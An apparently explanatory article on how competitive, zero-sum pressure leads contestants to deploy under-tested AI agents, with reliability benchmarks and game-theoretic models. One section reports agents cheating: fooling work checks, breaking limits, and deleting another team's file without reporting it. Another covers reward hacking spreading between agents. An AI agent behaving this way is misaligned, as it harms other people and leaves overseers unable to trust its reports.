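# How competitive pressure in zero-sum contests drives early adoption of unreliable AI agents

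## What are relative stakes, and how reliable are AI agents now?

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other side loses. If two friends bet ten dollars on a game of chess, one ends up ten dollars richer and the other ten dollars poorer. Elections, lawsuits, and some kinds of trading and marketing are close to zero-sum. Contestants can now hand part of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps with little human direction. Agents still make mistakes, some of them expensive, so a campaign manager or a law firm has to decide how much unreliability to accept. Having a rival can change that decision, because under some conditions a contestant gains by deploying an agent that would not be worth using if only its average results counted.

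Stakes are absolute when a person's payoff depends only on their own results. A driving test has absolute stakes because a learner who makes few enough mistakes passes, however well other candidates drive. Stakes are relative when the payoff depends on doing better than a rival. If a shop owner promises a promotion to whichever of two clerks sells more, a clerk with forty sales wins if the other has thirty-nine and loses if the other has forty-one. Zero-sum contests always have relative stakes, but so do some contests in which the total payoff can grow. The clerks' contest is one of these, because the owner profits from the extra sales.

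### How far elections, lawsuits, trading and marketing are zero-sum

An election for a single seat is almost wholly zero-sum between the two leading candidates, because only one can win it. The exceptions are the money and effort both campaigns spend and any reputation the loser carries into the next race. Voters can also suffer, for instance if a campaign's software gives them the wrong polling date, but this harm to third parties doesn't reduce the rivalry between the candidates.

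A lawsuit over money is zero-sum except for legal costs and the chance to settle, and those exceptions are large. Suppose a claim for $100,000 has even odds at trial and each side would spend $20,000 on lawyers. The claimant can expect to gain $30,000 ($50,000 minus legal costs), and the defendant can expect to lose $70,000 ($50,000 plus legal costs). Any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off than a trial. But once the parties have refused to settle and spent most of their legal budgets, nearly all the money still at stake is a transfer from one to the other.

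Trading is zero-sum only when investors measure their returns, before fees, against the market average. Suppose the market returns 8% in a year. If half of the invested money earned 10%, the other half must have earned 6%, because the two halves together are the market. Fees then reduce investors' combined return to less than 8%. In absolute terms, almost everyone who holds shares gains when prices rise, and both sides of a trade can benefit, as when an airline pays someone else to bear the risk of higher fuel prices. A fund manager whose bonus depends on beating the index therefore faces relative stakes, unlike a saver who just wants enough to retire on.

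In marketing, whether the stakes are relative depends on where the customers come from. A café that draws regulars from the café across the road gains what its neighbour loses. But if its advertisement brings in people who would have stayed at home, the neighbour loses nothing and may even gain some of the new customers. Most campaigns probably do both, and the seller seldom knows in what proportion.

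### Average success and consistency

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of markets with AI agents, distinguishes an agent from ordinary software by who sets the course of action. A search engine finds papers and leaves the reasoning to its user, whereas a research agent decides what to look for, reads, searches again and produces a finished report. Similarly, a user might tell an agent to get them to Leeds by noon on Friday for under fifty pounds. The agent looks up trains, compares them, fills in the form and pays. Because nobody checks the steps in between, a wrong date in the second step can lead the agent to buy a ticket that the user cannot return.

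An agent's failure rate is the share of uses in which it does something that harms the side using it. This average doesn't show how predictable the failures are. Suppose two agents each complete about half of a list of ten tasks. The first always completes the same five and fails at the other five, while the second has an even chance of completing any task on each attempt. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that reports average success would score both at about 50%. But someone who learns which five tasks the first agent can do can assign it only those, while no amount of experience with the second agent would help them predict when it will fail.

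Repeated runs distinguish the two. If an agent completes a task with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is $1-(1-p)^k$, which researchers write as pass@k. The chance that all $k$ runs succeed is $p^k$, written pass^k. For the erratic agent, with $p = 0.5$, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%.

Real tests also show a wide gap between completing a task once and completing it every time. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, gives agents eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one of its settings, xAI's Grok completed 20 tasks at least once, Google's Gemini 19 and Anthropic's Opus 17. Opus came last by that measure but first in tasks completed on all eight attempts, with six, compared with one for Grok and none for Gemini. Completing a task at least once matters to a user who can run a job eight times and recognise the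 good result, but a bank that leaves the agent alone with customers' accounts needs it to succeed every time.

Actual agents seem to fall somewhere between the two imaginary ones. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested one agent, built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three times under the same conditions on a set of planning and optimisation problems. On 32 easy tasks, the agent succeeded in 39.6% of runs. If every task had the same 39.6% chance of success, the agent would have completed about two tasks in all three runs and failed about seven in all three. It actually completed seven in all three and failed fourteen in all three. A fair part of its unreliability therefore came from particular tasks, which a patient user could find by testing, while the rest was closer to luck.

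Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency directly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated airline customer service. For each task they took the observed success rate p and computed $(2p-1)^2$, then averaged over tasks. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. A task with 90% success scores only 0.64. (Five runs flatter an erratic agent a little: pure coin-flipping would score 0.2 on average, by chance.)

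Consistency on this measure was low for every model. Overall reliability rose only slightly across 24 months of releases. This composite score also covers how well agents handle faults and reworded instructions and how well they predict their own success. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and almost zero in general assistance. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models have more ways to approach a task. Newer models did break the rules of the customer-service task less often and state their confidence more accurately. The newest models in the sample, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the leading ones, and the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Still, accuracy rose over the two years while consistency barely changed, which is a reason not to infer one from the other.

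### How errors compound

An AI agent that rarely fails at any single step can still fail at most of its tasks, because most agent tasks are chains of steps in which an early mistake makes later steps fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, a chain of 20 steps succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chain succeeds about 82% of the time. To complete the whole chain 95% of the time, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

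Assuming that each step fails independently probably makes the arithmetic too pessimistic. Agents can notice a mistake and go back. Errors also cluster, so one misread instruction can spoil ten steps in one run and leave other runs unaffected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the October estimate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. As a rough check, if a task twice as long were equivalent to two independent shorter ones, the success rate would have fallen to about 21% (0.46 squared), well below the estimated 35%. Part of the reason for the difference may be that researchers choose which long tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warned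 that such choices affect its comparison over time.

### Late-2026 figures, and what they count

The kind of task mattered more than its length. By the same estimates, between August and mid-October OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. The other 75% includes jobs that a researcher rescued halfway, as well as jobs that took an afternoon and produced nothing. These are one company's agents, working for people who know them unusually well. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, states that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

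Agents also sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks, fooling the check on their work or breaking a limit they should have respected in order to finish. The security company Gray Swan tests how often this happens as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. Over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

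Cheating and failure, as defined here, only partly overlap. An agent that misreads an invoice by mistake harms its user without cheating, and some cheating harms only outsiders. Counts of cheating can also be too low. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on an automated monitor that reads the full record of a model's reasoning and actions, and the institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. The tracker does show that agents vary widely, so two buyers who each deploy "an AI agent" in the same month may be taking risks that differ by a factor of nearly eighty. That ranking applies only to cheating. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads.

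### Known and unknown failure rates

An agent is under-tested when someone deploys it before having a sound estimate of its failure rate in that use. This depends on what the user knows, so an agent that fails 1% of the time can be under-tested and one that fails 20% of the time may not be. A law firm that knows its agent gets one filing in ten wrong can pay someone to check every filing, keep the agent away from important cases, or decide that the savings are worth the errors. A firm that has never measured the rate can't make these choices sensibly, even if its agent is more reliable.

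Sound estimates take more runs than people tend to expect. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a run of attempts without a success does not show that the true success rate is zero. Likewise, an agent that completes 20 trials without a mistake could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, a tester needs 299 clean trials, and more if a single one goes wrong. Gray Swan repeated each variant of its scenarios five times, and its 4.1% estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

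Testing an agent in its intended use matters as much as the number of trials. OpenAI's 79% would have been a poor guide to its 25%, and neither figure predicts how often a legal research tool invents a case or a campaign chatbot misstates a fact. An agent's reliability also depends on the other agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which found that agents that rarely cheat alone mostly do so after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Testing one agent by itself is therefore a poor measure of how reliable a few hundred will be when they share their work, and their failures are likely to come in clusters.

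A user can easily get partial evidence of an agent's reliability by repeating a request and comparing the runs, even without knowing the correct answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents were right 90.2% of the time where they chose the same tools in the same order across runs, against 61.2% where the sequence varied more. An agent may still be consistently wrong, however. For anything with serious consequences, a user needs a deployment standard, which is a rule for the testing and checking required before an agent goes into use and while it is in use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a standard for finance that requires repeated runs, with more of them where mistakes would do more damage, and minimum acceptable results set before the first run. The minimums need to be set first because a team that has already seen its agent's scores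 can always choose minimums that the agent meets.

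## When does an agent that often fails still raise the chance of winning?

In a contest, the highest acceptable failure rate for an agent depends on who is ahead. A contestant who is behind can improve their chance of winning by using an agent that does more harm than good on average, while one who is well ahead can reduce theirs even with an agent that helps on average. Both results follow from a short calculation, which assumes for now that the rival doesn't respond.

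### How the margin and luck set the chance of winning

Let $d$ be the margin, meaning the number of points by which a contestant expects to finish ahead. It is negative for a contestant who is behind. Luck then pushes the final result up or down. If luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, the contestant wins with probability

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi(d/\sigma)$$

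where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $x$. With $\sigma = 4$, a contestant who is 6 points ahead wins 93.3% of the time, and one who is 6 points behind wins 6.7% of the time.

Some real contests fit this description fairly well. Stern (1991), in *On the Probability of Winning a Football Game*, compared three seasons of American football results with the point spread, which is the favourite's expected lead. The differences fitted a normal distribution with a standard deviation of just under 14 points. For elections, Good Morning America's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away from a blowout* reports that the forecasters at 538 simulated polling errors in 2024 with a spread of 3.8 points, and with extreme errors somewhat more likely than under a normal distribution. A 6-point lead therefore wins much less often in football, about two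 games in three, than in an election with a spread of 4.

An agent can change the chance of winning, $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, by changing the average margin $d$ or the spread $\sigma$. A small improvement in the average helps most when the contest is close, and for a given gap it helps the favourite as much as the underdog. When $\sigma = 4$, one extra point on average adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of winning if the contestants are evenly matched, but only about 3 if the expected gap between them is 6 points.

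Extra variance moves each contestant's chance of winning towards 50%. If $\sigma$ rises from 4 to 5, a contestant who is 6 points behind goes from 6.7% to 11.5%, and one who is 6 points ahead drops from 93.3% to 88.5%. In an exact tie, the chances don't change. Variance by itself therefore helps only the side that is behind. Small improvements matter most in close races, and people sometimes wrongly conclude from this that gambling pays off there too.

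Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, worked out how much average score an underdog should give up for more variance. The rule is to maximise

$$Z = \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{opp}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_{\text{opp}}^2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a team's score and "opp" marks the opponent's. In one example, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, against an opponent who makes 55% of its two-pointers. By shooting only threes, the team gives up 10% of its expected score and raises the variance by about 90%. It should make the switch once its deficit exceeds roughly 0.39 points per remaining possession, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left. A favourite should do the reverse. Skinner shows that a leading team can gain by fouling its opponents, which sends them to take one-point free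 throws, even when this raises their average score.

### An agent that loses points on average

Suppose an agent adds 1 point in the 90% of uses when it works and subtracts 12 points in the 10% when it fails. For a campaign, the agent might be a chatbot that answers voters' questions, and a failure might be a false answer that makes the news. The average effect is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 12 = -0.3$ points, so anyone paid a fixed sum per point should decline it.

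A tied contestant should use the agent, because it raises the overall chance of winning from 50% to 53.9%. The agent has a 90% chance of working, which would raise the chance of winning to 59.9%, and a 10% chance of failing, which would lower it to about 0.1%. For a contestant who is 6 points behind, using the agent raises the overall chance of winning from 6.7% to 9.5%, but for one who is 6 points ahead, it lowers that chance from 93.3% to 87.1%.

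An agent that often fails can still raise the chance of winning because losing by 12 points is no worse than losing by 1. A tied contestant would lose half the time without the agent, so half of the agent's failures don't change the result. For a contestant who is 6 points behind, 93% of failures don't change it. A leader would usually win without the agent, so nearly every failure turns a win into a loss.

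The agent helps in a tie because its results are usually slightly good and only occasionally disastrous. The two effects described earlier don't explain this gain, since the agent's average effect is negative and extra variance doesn't help a tied contestant. Someone who put only the agent's mean and variance into Skinner's formula would get a 47.9% chance of winning for the tied contestant and wrongly advise against deployment. Skinner warns of this kind of error for the "Hail Mary", a long and desperate pass in American football, because the formula works poorly when the result depends on a single play.

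*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) examines contests in which contestants can choose any pattern of results with a given average. In theory, when one winner in a large field takes everything, contestants prefer mostly modest scores with a few very high ones. When everyone except the worst performer gets the same prize, they prefer mostly good scores with a few very low ones. Laboratory participants largely behaved as the theory predicts. The agent in the example has the second pattern, so it would suit a contestant who needs to beat one rival, or to avoid coming last, better than one who needs to beat fifty rivals at once.

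### Tolerated failure rates

The tolerated failure rate is the highest failure rate at which deploying the agent still pays. Write $g$ for the points gained when it works and $L$ for the points lost when it fails. At the tolerated rate $f^*$, the expected gain in the chance of winning exactly offsets the expected loss, which gives

$$f^* = \frac{\Phi\left(\frac{d+g}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\left(\frac{d+g}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{d-L}{\sigma}\right)}$$

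For someone who earns by the point, the rate is $1/(1+12)$, or 7.7%. The table compares this user with three contestants. Its last column gives the number of trials without a failure needed to rule out a higher rate, again at 95% confidence.

| User | Effect if the agent works | Effect if it fails | Tolerated failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points ahead | +2.7 percentage points | −86.6 percentage points | 3.0% | 99 |
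| Earns by the point | +1 point | −12 points | 7.7% | 38 |
| Tied | +9.9 percentage points | −49.9 percentage points | 16.5% | 17 |
| 6 points behind | +3.9 percentage points | −6.7 percentage points | 36.8% | 7 |

When considering the same agent, the leader needs fourteen times as many failure-free trials as the trailing contestant before using it. This difference can arise without either being reckless, because each wants enough evidence to justify their own decision.

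With these numbers, competition makes a contestant more tolerant of failure than someone rewarded for each point only while the contestant's lead is below about 3.2 points, which corresponds to a 79% chance of winning. With a larger lead, the contestant tolerates less failure. For example, an agent that fails 5% of the time adds 0.35 points on average but would still lower the chance of winning for a contestant who is 6 points ahead.

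*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI systems whose accuracy varies from task to task, distinguishes two groups of users. Those who can easily correct errors care mainly about average capability, while those whose errors are damaging or irreversible care far more about rare extreme failures. A leading contestant belongs to the second group. A trailing contestant fits neither, because a very large failure hurts them less than its effect on the average would suggest.

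Contestants who can tolerate a high failure rate may still gain little from an agent. Someone 12 points behind can tolerate a failure rate of about 55%, but the agent that fails 10% of the time raises their chance of winning only from 0.13% to 0.27%. That agent helps most when its user is a little over 2 points behind, where it adds about 5.3 percentage points. If deployment takes money or staff time, contestants who are slightly behind should therefore be the most eager to adopt it, and those furthest behind may not adopt it at all.

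### Penalties, repeated use and other assumptions

The calculation assumes that only the prize matters. If a failure also carries a penalty outside the contest, such as a fine or a lost licence, which the user suffers whether they win or lose, that penalty is added to the formula's denominator as a fraction of the value of winning. A penalty of a tenth of the prize lowers the failure rate a tied contestant tolerates only from 16.5% to 14.2%, but roughly halves the rate for a contestant who is 6 behind, from 36.8% to 18.9%. At half the prize, the tied contestant tolerates 9.0% and the trailing one 6.4%. The penalty affects underdogs more because a failure barely lowers their chance of winning, so the penalty is most of what they lose by failing. Harm to people outside the contest has no such effect unless someone makes the user pay for it.

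Whether the agent helps also depends on whether failure comes as one large loss or several small ones. Suppose the contestant uses the agent on ten small independent jobs, each of which adds 0.1 points or, 10% of the time, loses 1.2. The average effect is still −0.3 points, but failures tend to even out. The tied contestant's chance of winning falls from 50% to 47.3%, and even the chance of the one who is 6 points behind falls slightly, from 6.7% to 6.6%. So the argument for unreliable agents is strong when a single use can decide the contest, or when one fault would spoil many uses together, and weak for routine work with independent errors.

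Fatter tails weaken the result but don't reverse it. If luck follows the type of distribution that 538 used, still with a spread of 4, the contestant who is 6 behind starts with a higher chance of winning, 9.7%, and so has more to lose if the agent fails. The failure rate they can tolerate drops from 36.8% to about 28%.

The example also assumes the user knows the agent's failure rate exactly, whereas real users often have little more than a guess. Because the chance of winning falls linearly as the failure rate rises, a user making a single decision needs only the average of the rates they think possible. A tied contestant who believes the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 28% would deploy at once, since the average is 15%. Testing first would be better if it were free and quick, because it would show whether to hold back, but deploying an under-tested agent can still seem worthwhile.

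Finally, this analysis assumes a single rival who does not respond. The pattern may change with more contestants. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) finds that when more than two funds compete, all start with maximum risk, and the leader is then the one with reason to adjust. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) describes the usual view that leaders play safe and followers gamble, but also cites a 2003 study by Taylor in which leading fund managers took more risk.

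### Why a favourite may also gamble

Economists call an underdog's preference for risk "gambling for resurrection". Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck show in *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition* that even a favourite may want risk if it changes how hard the two sides work.

In the model, a challenger chooses a low-risk or high-risk campaign, and the incumbent sees the choice. Both then choose low or high effort in raising funds. Low effort is no burden to either, while high effort is a greater burden for the underdog than for the favourite. The challenger can be the underdog or the favourite. High risk makes luck matter more, so effort helps less.

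In their experiment, the winner gets 100 units of play money. If both sides make the same effort, each wins half the time. If only one side works hard, it wins 75% of the time under low risk and 62.5% under high risk. Working hard therefore raises a contestant's expected winnings by 25 units under low risk but only 12.5 under high risk, and a contestant should do it only if it costs less than that.

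Suppose high effort costs the favourite 8 and the underdog 60. The favourite will always work hard and the underdog never will, so risk affects only the odds of winning. The favourite prefers low risk, which keeps its chance at 75%, and the underdog prefers high risk, which raises its chance from 25% to 37.5%. Kräkel and colleagues call this the likelihood effect. It is also why variance helps underdogs and hurts favourites in $\Phi(d/\sigma)$.

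If the costs are nearly equal, at 22 and 24, both sides work hard under low risk and neither does under high risk. Each wins half the time in both cases, but under high risk they keep the money they would have spent, without having to negotiate. This cost effect gives even the favourite a reason to choose high risk.

The discouragement effect appears when high effort costs the favourite 8 and the underdog 24. Under low risk, both work hard and each has a 50% chance of winning. Under high risk, only the favourite works hard, and its chance rises to 62.5%. The underdog would also choose high risk if it could, even though its chance of winning falls to 37.5%, because it saves 24 units of effort and loses only 12.5 units of expected prize.

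Using an unreliable AI agent could be similar to running the risky campaign, with some differences. Risk in this model makes very good and very bad luck equally more likely, whereas the agent in the earlier example has a long tail of bad results only. The rival is also discouraged only if it knows about the risk before deciding how hard to work, so a campaign that used an agent secretly would not get this effect. An earlier draft, *Risk Taking and Investing in Electoral Competition* (Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, 2009), mentions other contests the analysis could cover, including lawsuits over brand names and patents, and advertising by firms that want to become market leader.

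### What 720 students chose

Kräkel and colleagues tested the model on 720 students in Cologne. The game had six versions, one for each combination of the three cost settings and the two possible risk-takers, the favourite or the underdog. Participants practised for ten rounds, then played five rounds against a different person each time, and one of the five determined their pay. The instructions avoided words such as "favourite", "risk" and "politician". In theory, everyone who had the choice should have picked high risk, except favourites in the likelihood setting.

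| Setting | Cost of high effort (favourite, underdog) | Favourites who chose high risk | Underdogs who chose high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8, 60 | 32% | 73% |
| Discouragement | 8, 24 | 33% | 59% |
| Cost | 22, 24 | 52% | 49% |

The clearest support comes from the likelihood setting, where underdogs mostly gambled and favourites mostly played safe. Underdogs also gambled more often the larger their disadvantage was. But more than a quarter of underdogs played safe even when that could only hurt them. In the discouragement setting, underdogs' preference for risk was too weak to be statistically convincing. Participants' stated willingness to take risks did not predict what they chose, which suggests that position in the contest mattered more than temperament. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found no significant link between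 risk preferences and unsafe choices.

In theory, favourites in the discouragement setting should choose high risk. Two-thirds chose low risk instead, and they may have been right. Many underdogs slacked off even under low risk, so favourites had less to gain from discouraging them. Given how often underdogs worked hard, a hard-working favourite could expect about 53 units after costs with low risk and 51 with high risk. In the cost setting, most participants who chose low risk then worked hard, as if they wanted to keep control of the result, while most who chose high risk saved their effort.

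The experiment is better evidence for the theory than the campaigns Kräkel and colleagues use to illustrate it. They suggest that Bob Dole took a risky position on immigration in 1996 because he was far behind, that John Kerry took one on the minimum wage in 2004 to avoid costly campaigning in a tied race, and that Barack Obama took one on health care in 2008 to discourage a trailing opponent. If underdogs, equals and favourites may all have reason to gamble, we can't infer from a candidate's gamble which effect was at work, or whether any was. To test the theory on real campaigns, a researcher would need to measure how costly effort was for each side.

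### Equal rivals and overconfident ones

The cost effect is strongest between equals. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) analysed contestants who choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. He found a single equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side wants to change alone), with excessive risk and little effort. Risk makes the result depend more on luck and less on effort, so both contestants can work less. Checking an agent's output takes effort, so two evenly matched firms could end up using risky tools with hardly any checking. Hvide also found that a contest's organiser can reverse this by giving the top prize to the contestant with the most moderate result, but an election or a lawsuit is unlikely to be decided that way.

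Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, add overconfidence to this kind of contest. In their main example, the prize is worth 30, and each player's luck has a standard deviation of 2 if they play safe or 4 if they gamble. With realistic beliefs, each of two equal players would spend about 4.2 on effort if both played safe and 2.1 if both gambled. Each wins half the time either way, so both gamble to save effort. If each player overrates their own ability by less than about 0.93 points, both still gamble. Above about 0.96 points, both play safe, because each believes they are the favourite, with a lead to protect.

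The same mistake would make a contestant too strict with an AI agent. A tied campaign that believes it is 6 points ahead would tolerate a failure rate of 3.0% when it should tolerate 16.5%, and would turn down the agent in the earlier example even though it would help. Overconfidence in the agent would make a contestant too lenient. A campaign that really is 6 points ahead, and believes the agent fails 2% of the time when it actually fails 10% of the time, would deploy it and cut its chance of winning from 93.3% to 87.1%. Jacober and Santos-Pinto model only people's confidence in themselves, so their result doesn't suggest that a confident team will also be careful about the tools it trusts.

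## What happens when both sides can deploy, and when being first pays?

If both sides in a tied contest can use the agent that fails 10% of the time, each has a reason to deploy it, and neither ends up more likely to win. The table shows one contestant's chance of winning when the rival can use an identical agent and the two agents fail independently.

| | Rival declines | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
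| Contestant declines | 50% | 46.1% |
| Contestant deploys | 53.9% | 50% |

Deploying adds 3.9 percentage points in either column, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does, provided its private cost (fees, staff time and so on) is below 3.9% of the value of winning. Suppose winning is worth $1 million and the agent costs $20,000. If neither side deploys, each can expect $500,000. A side that deploys alone can expect about $519,000 and leaves its rival with $461,000. If both deploy, each can expect $480,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would prefer that neither had the agent, but a side that gave it up alone would lose another $19,000.

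People outside the contest face more failures. The chance that at least one of the two agents fails is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%, compared with 10% when only one side deploys. If the agents are chatbots that answer voters' questions, more voters get false answers while each candidate's chance of winning stays the same. More voters also get quick, correct answers, which could outweigh the harm if the tool is useful enough.

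Rivals who meet often may escape the dilemma. Two law firms that face each other every month could each hold off on deploying agents for as long as the other does, but this is harder for two candidates who will meet only once.

### Positional arms races

The economist Robert Frank has studied many cases with this structure. In *Social norms as positional arms control agreements*, he defines a positional arms race as a series of escalating, mutually offsetting investments by rivals whose rewards depend on relative performance. His examples include advertising wars, steroid use and cram courses for college entrance tests. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) describes job candidates who buy expensive suits to impress interviewers. Once some do, the others must match them or risk losing the job, and when all have spent more, each has the same chance as before.

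Ice hockey is a closer parallel to AI agents because the players give up safety for an advantage. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times describes the economist Thomas Schelling's puzzle about why players left to themselves skate without helmets, yet almost always vote in secret ballots to require them. A player who takes off his helmet may gain a small edge, but the edge disappears when everyone does it, while the risk of injury remains.

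Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that relative stakes produce waste only when people care more about relative position in one area than in another. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among smaller ones than a 4,000-square-foot house among larger ones. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. They therefore spend too much on houses and take too little time off. Two countries in a military arms race similarly give up consumption at home for weapons that leave neither more secure. Frank argues that there would be no arms race if they cared as much about relative consumption as about relative military strength.

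How much is wasted on an agent therefore depends on what the contestant gives up for it. A campaign that funds one by cutting its television advertising replaces one contest expense with another, so little extra is wasted. If it instead takes staff away from fact-checking, it gives up something that voters value even when fact-checking does nothing for the campaign's relative position.

### When rivals' agents fail together

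In a tied contest, the incentive to deploy is the same whether the two agents fail independently or together, since each side wins half the time if both deploy. But two agents that always failed together would cause trouble 10% of the time, instead of 19% if they failed independently, and both would fail whenever there was trouble.

When one side is ahead, its best choice can depend on whether both sides' risky options tend to fail together. Nieken and Sliwka (2008), in *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, analysed two contestants who choose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy. One may start with a lead, and the two risky results can have any degree of correlation. According to the summary in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024), the theory predicts that if the risky results are uncorrelated, the leader plays safe and the trailing contestant gambles.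 If they are correlated, the leader also takes the risky option, to protect the lead. Participants in Nieken and Sliwka's laboratory experiment mostly behaved as predicted.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the safe strategy involves no luck, and the risky one has the same average but a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If only the underdog gambles, the variance of the final margin is $\sigma^2$. If both gamble and their results have correlation $\rho$, the variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. A leader wants as little variance as possible, so they should copy the gamble when $\rho$ is above 0.5. With a 6-point lead and $\sigma = 4$, a leader who plays safe against a gambler wins 93.3% of the time. Gambling independently would lower that to 85.6%, while gambling with a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 99.1%.

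The same can happen with the AI agent. The next table shows a favourite's chance of winning with a 6-point lead, once the contest's usual luck is restored.

| | Underdog declines | Underdog deploys, independent failures | Underdog deploys, identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite declines | 93.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Favourite deploys | 87.1% | 85.9% | 93.3% |

If the two sides' agents fail independently, the favourite should always decline to deploy and the underdog should always deploy. If the agents fail identically, the favourite wants to match the underdog's choice, because an agent that both sides use affects both equally, while the underdog wants to differ. No pair of fixed choices is then stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomise, with the underdog deploying 69% of the time and the favourite 31%. The underdog wins 8.6% of contests, compared with 9.5% when failures are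 independent. If the favourite can see what the underdog has deployed and copy it in time, the underdog gains nothing.

Two rivals whose agents run on the same AI model would probably fall between these extremes. Both agents might give the same wrong answer about a registration deadline, but they wouldn't share an error that came from a document only one campaign had uploaded. The favourite gains by copying only if the correlation between failures exceeds about 0.62. At that level, when one agent fails, the other also fails about two-thirds of the time. Whether agents built on one model are that correlated needs to be tested, and is likely to vary by task. If they are, underdogs have a reason to choose an unusual model, and favourites to choose whatever their rivals use.

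The M6 competition, a year-long investment contest that 163 teams completed, provides some evidence on standing apart from rivals. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) calculates how a team can reach a top rank by adjusting its correlation with its rivals, which it does by changing how much it bets on falling prices. Schneider and colleagues found that teams with extreme results, good or bad, depended less on the market benchmarks. That fits the theory, but a large field with many ranks differs from a contest between two sides, and the teams may have had other reasons for their choices.

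A shared model also weakens the incentive to report its faults. Suppose two tied campaigns both use the agent, and one finds the cause of the agent's failures. If that campaign guards against the fault privately, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%. If it tells the developer, who then repairs the agent for everyone, its chance stays at 50%.

### How a rival shortens testing

The tied contestant who thinks the agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 2% or 28% has a 50.9% chance of winning if it deploys at once. If it first learned the rate by testing, it would deploy the agent at 2%, for a 58.7% chance of winning, and reject it at 28%, for a 50% chance. The average is 54.3%, so a free and conclusive test is worth about 3.4 percentage points.

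Testing is worth less when a rival may deploy first. Suppose the first side to deploy reaches all the voters such an agent could win over, leaving none for the second. If the rival deploys an untested agent while the careful contestant is still testing, the careful contestant's chance of winning drops to 49.1%. Testing is then better than deploying at once only if the chance of the rival doing this is below about 65%.

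The longest worthwhile test therefore depends on how soon the rival is likely to deploy. If the rival will never deploy, the contestant can test for as long as the contest allows. If the rival has a 10% chance of deploying in any given week, a test must finish within about ten weeks to be worth starting. At 20% a week the limit falls to just under five weeks, and at 30% to just under three.

The rival can make the same calculation, which may shorten testing further. Suppose each team also repairs faults as it tests, so that its agent's failure rate starts at 20% and drops by 2 percentage points a week, reaching 2% after nine weeks. A failure lowers a tied contestant's chance of winning by about 50 percentage points, so each skipped week of testing lowers it by about 1 point. Deploying at least a week before the rival raises it by 6 points. Once the rival has deployed first, a team has no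 more reason to hurry and completes the nine weeks.

| Weeks of testing by the first to deploy | Failure rate | Loss from extra failures | First mover's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 1 point | 55% |
| 7 | 6% | 2 points | 54% |
| 6 | 8% | 3 points | 53% |
| 5 | 10% | 4 points | 52% |
| 4 | 12% | 5 points | 51% |
| 3 | 14% | 6 points | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 7 points | 49% |

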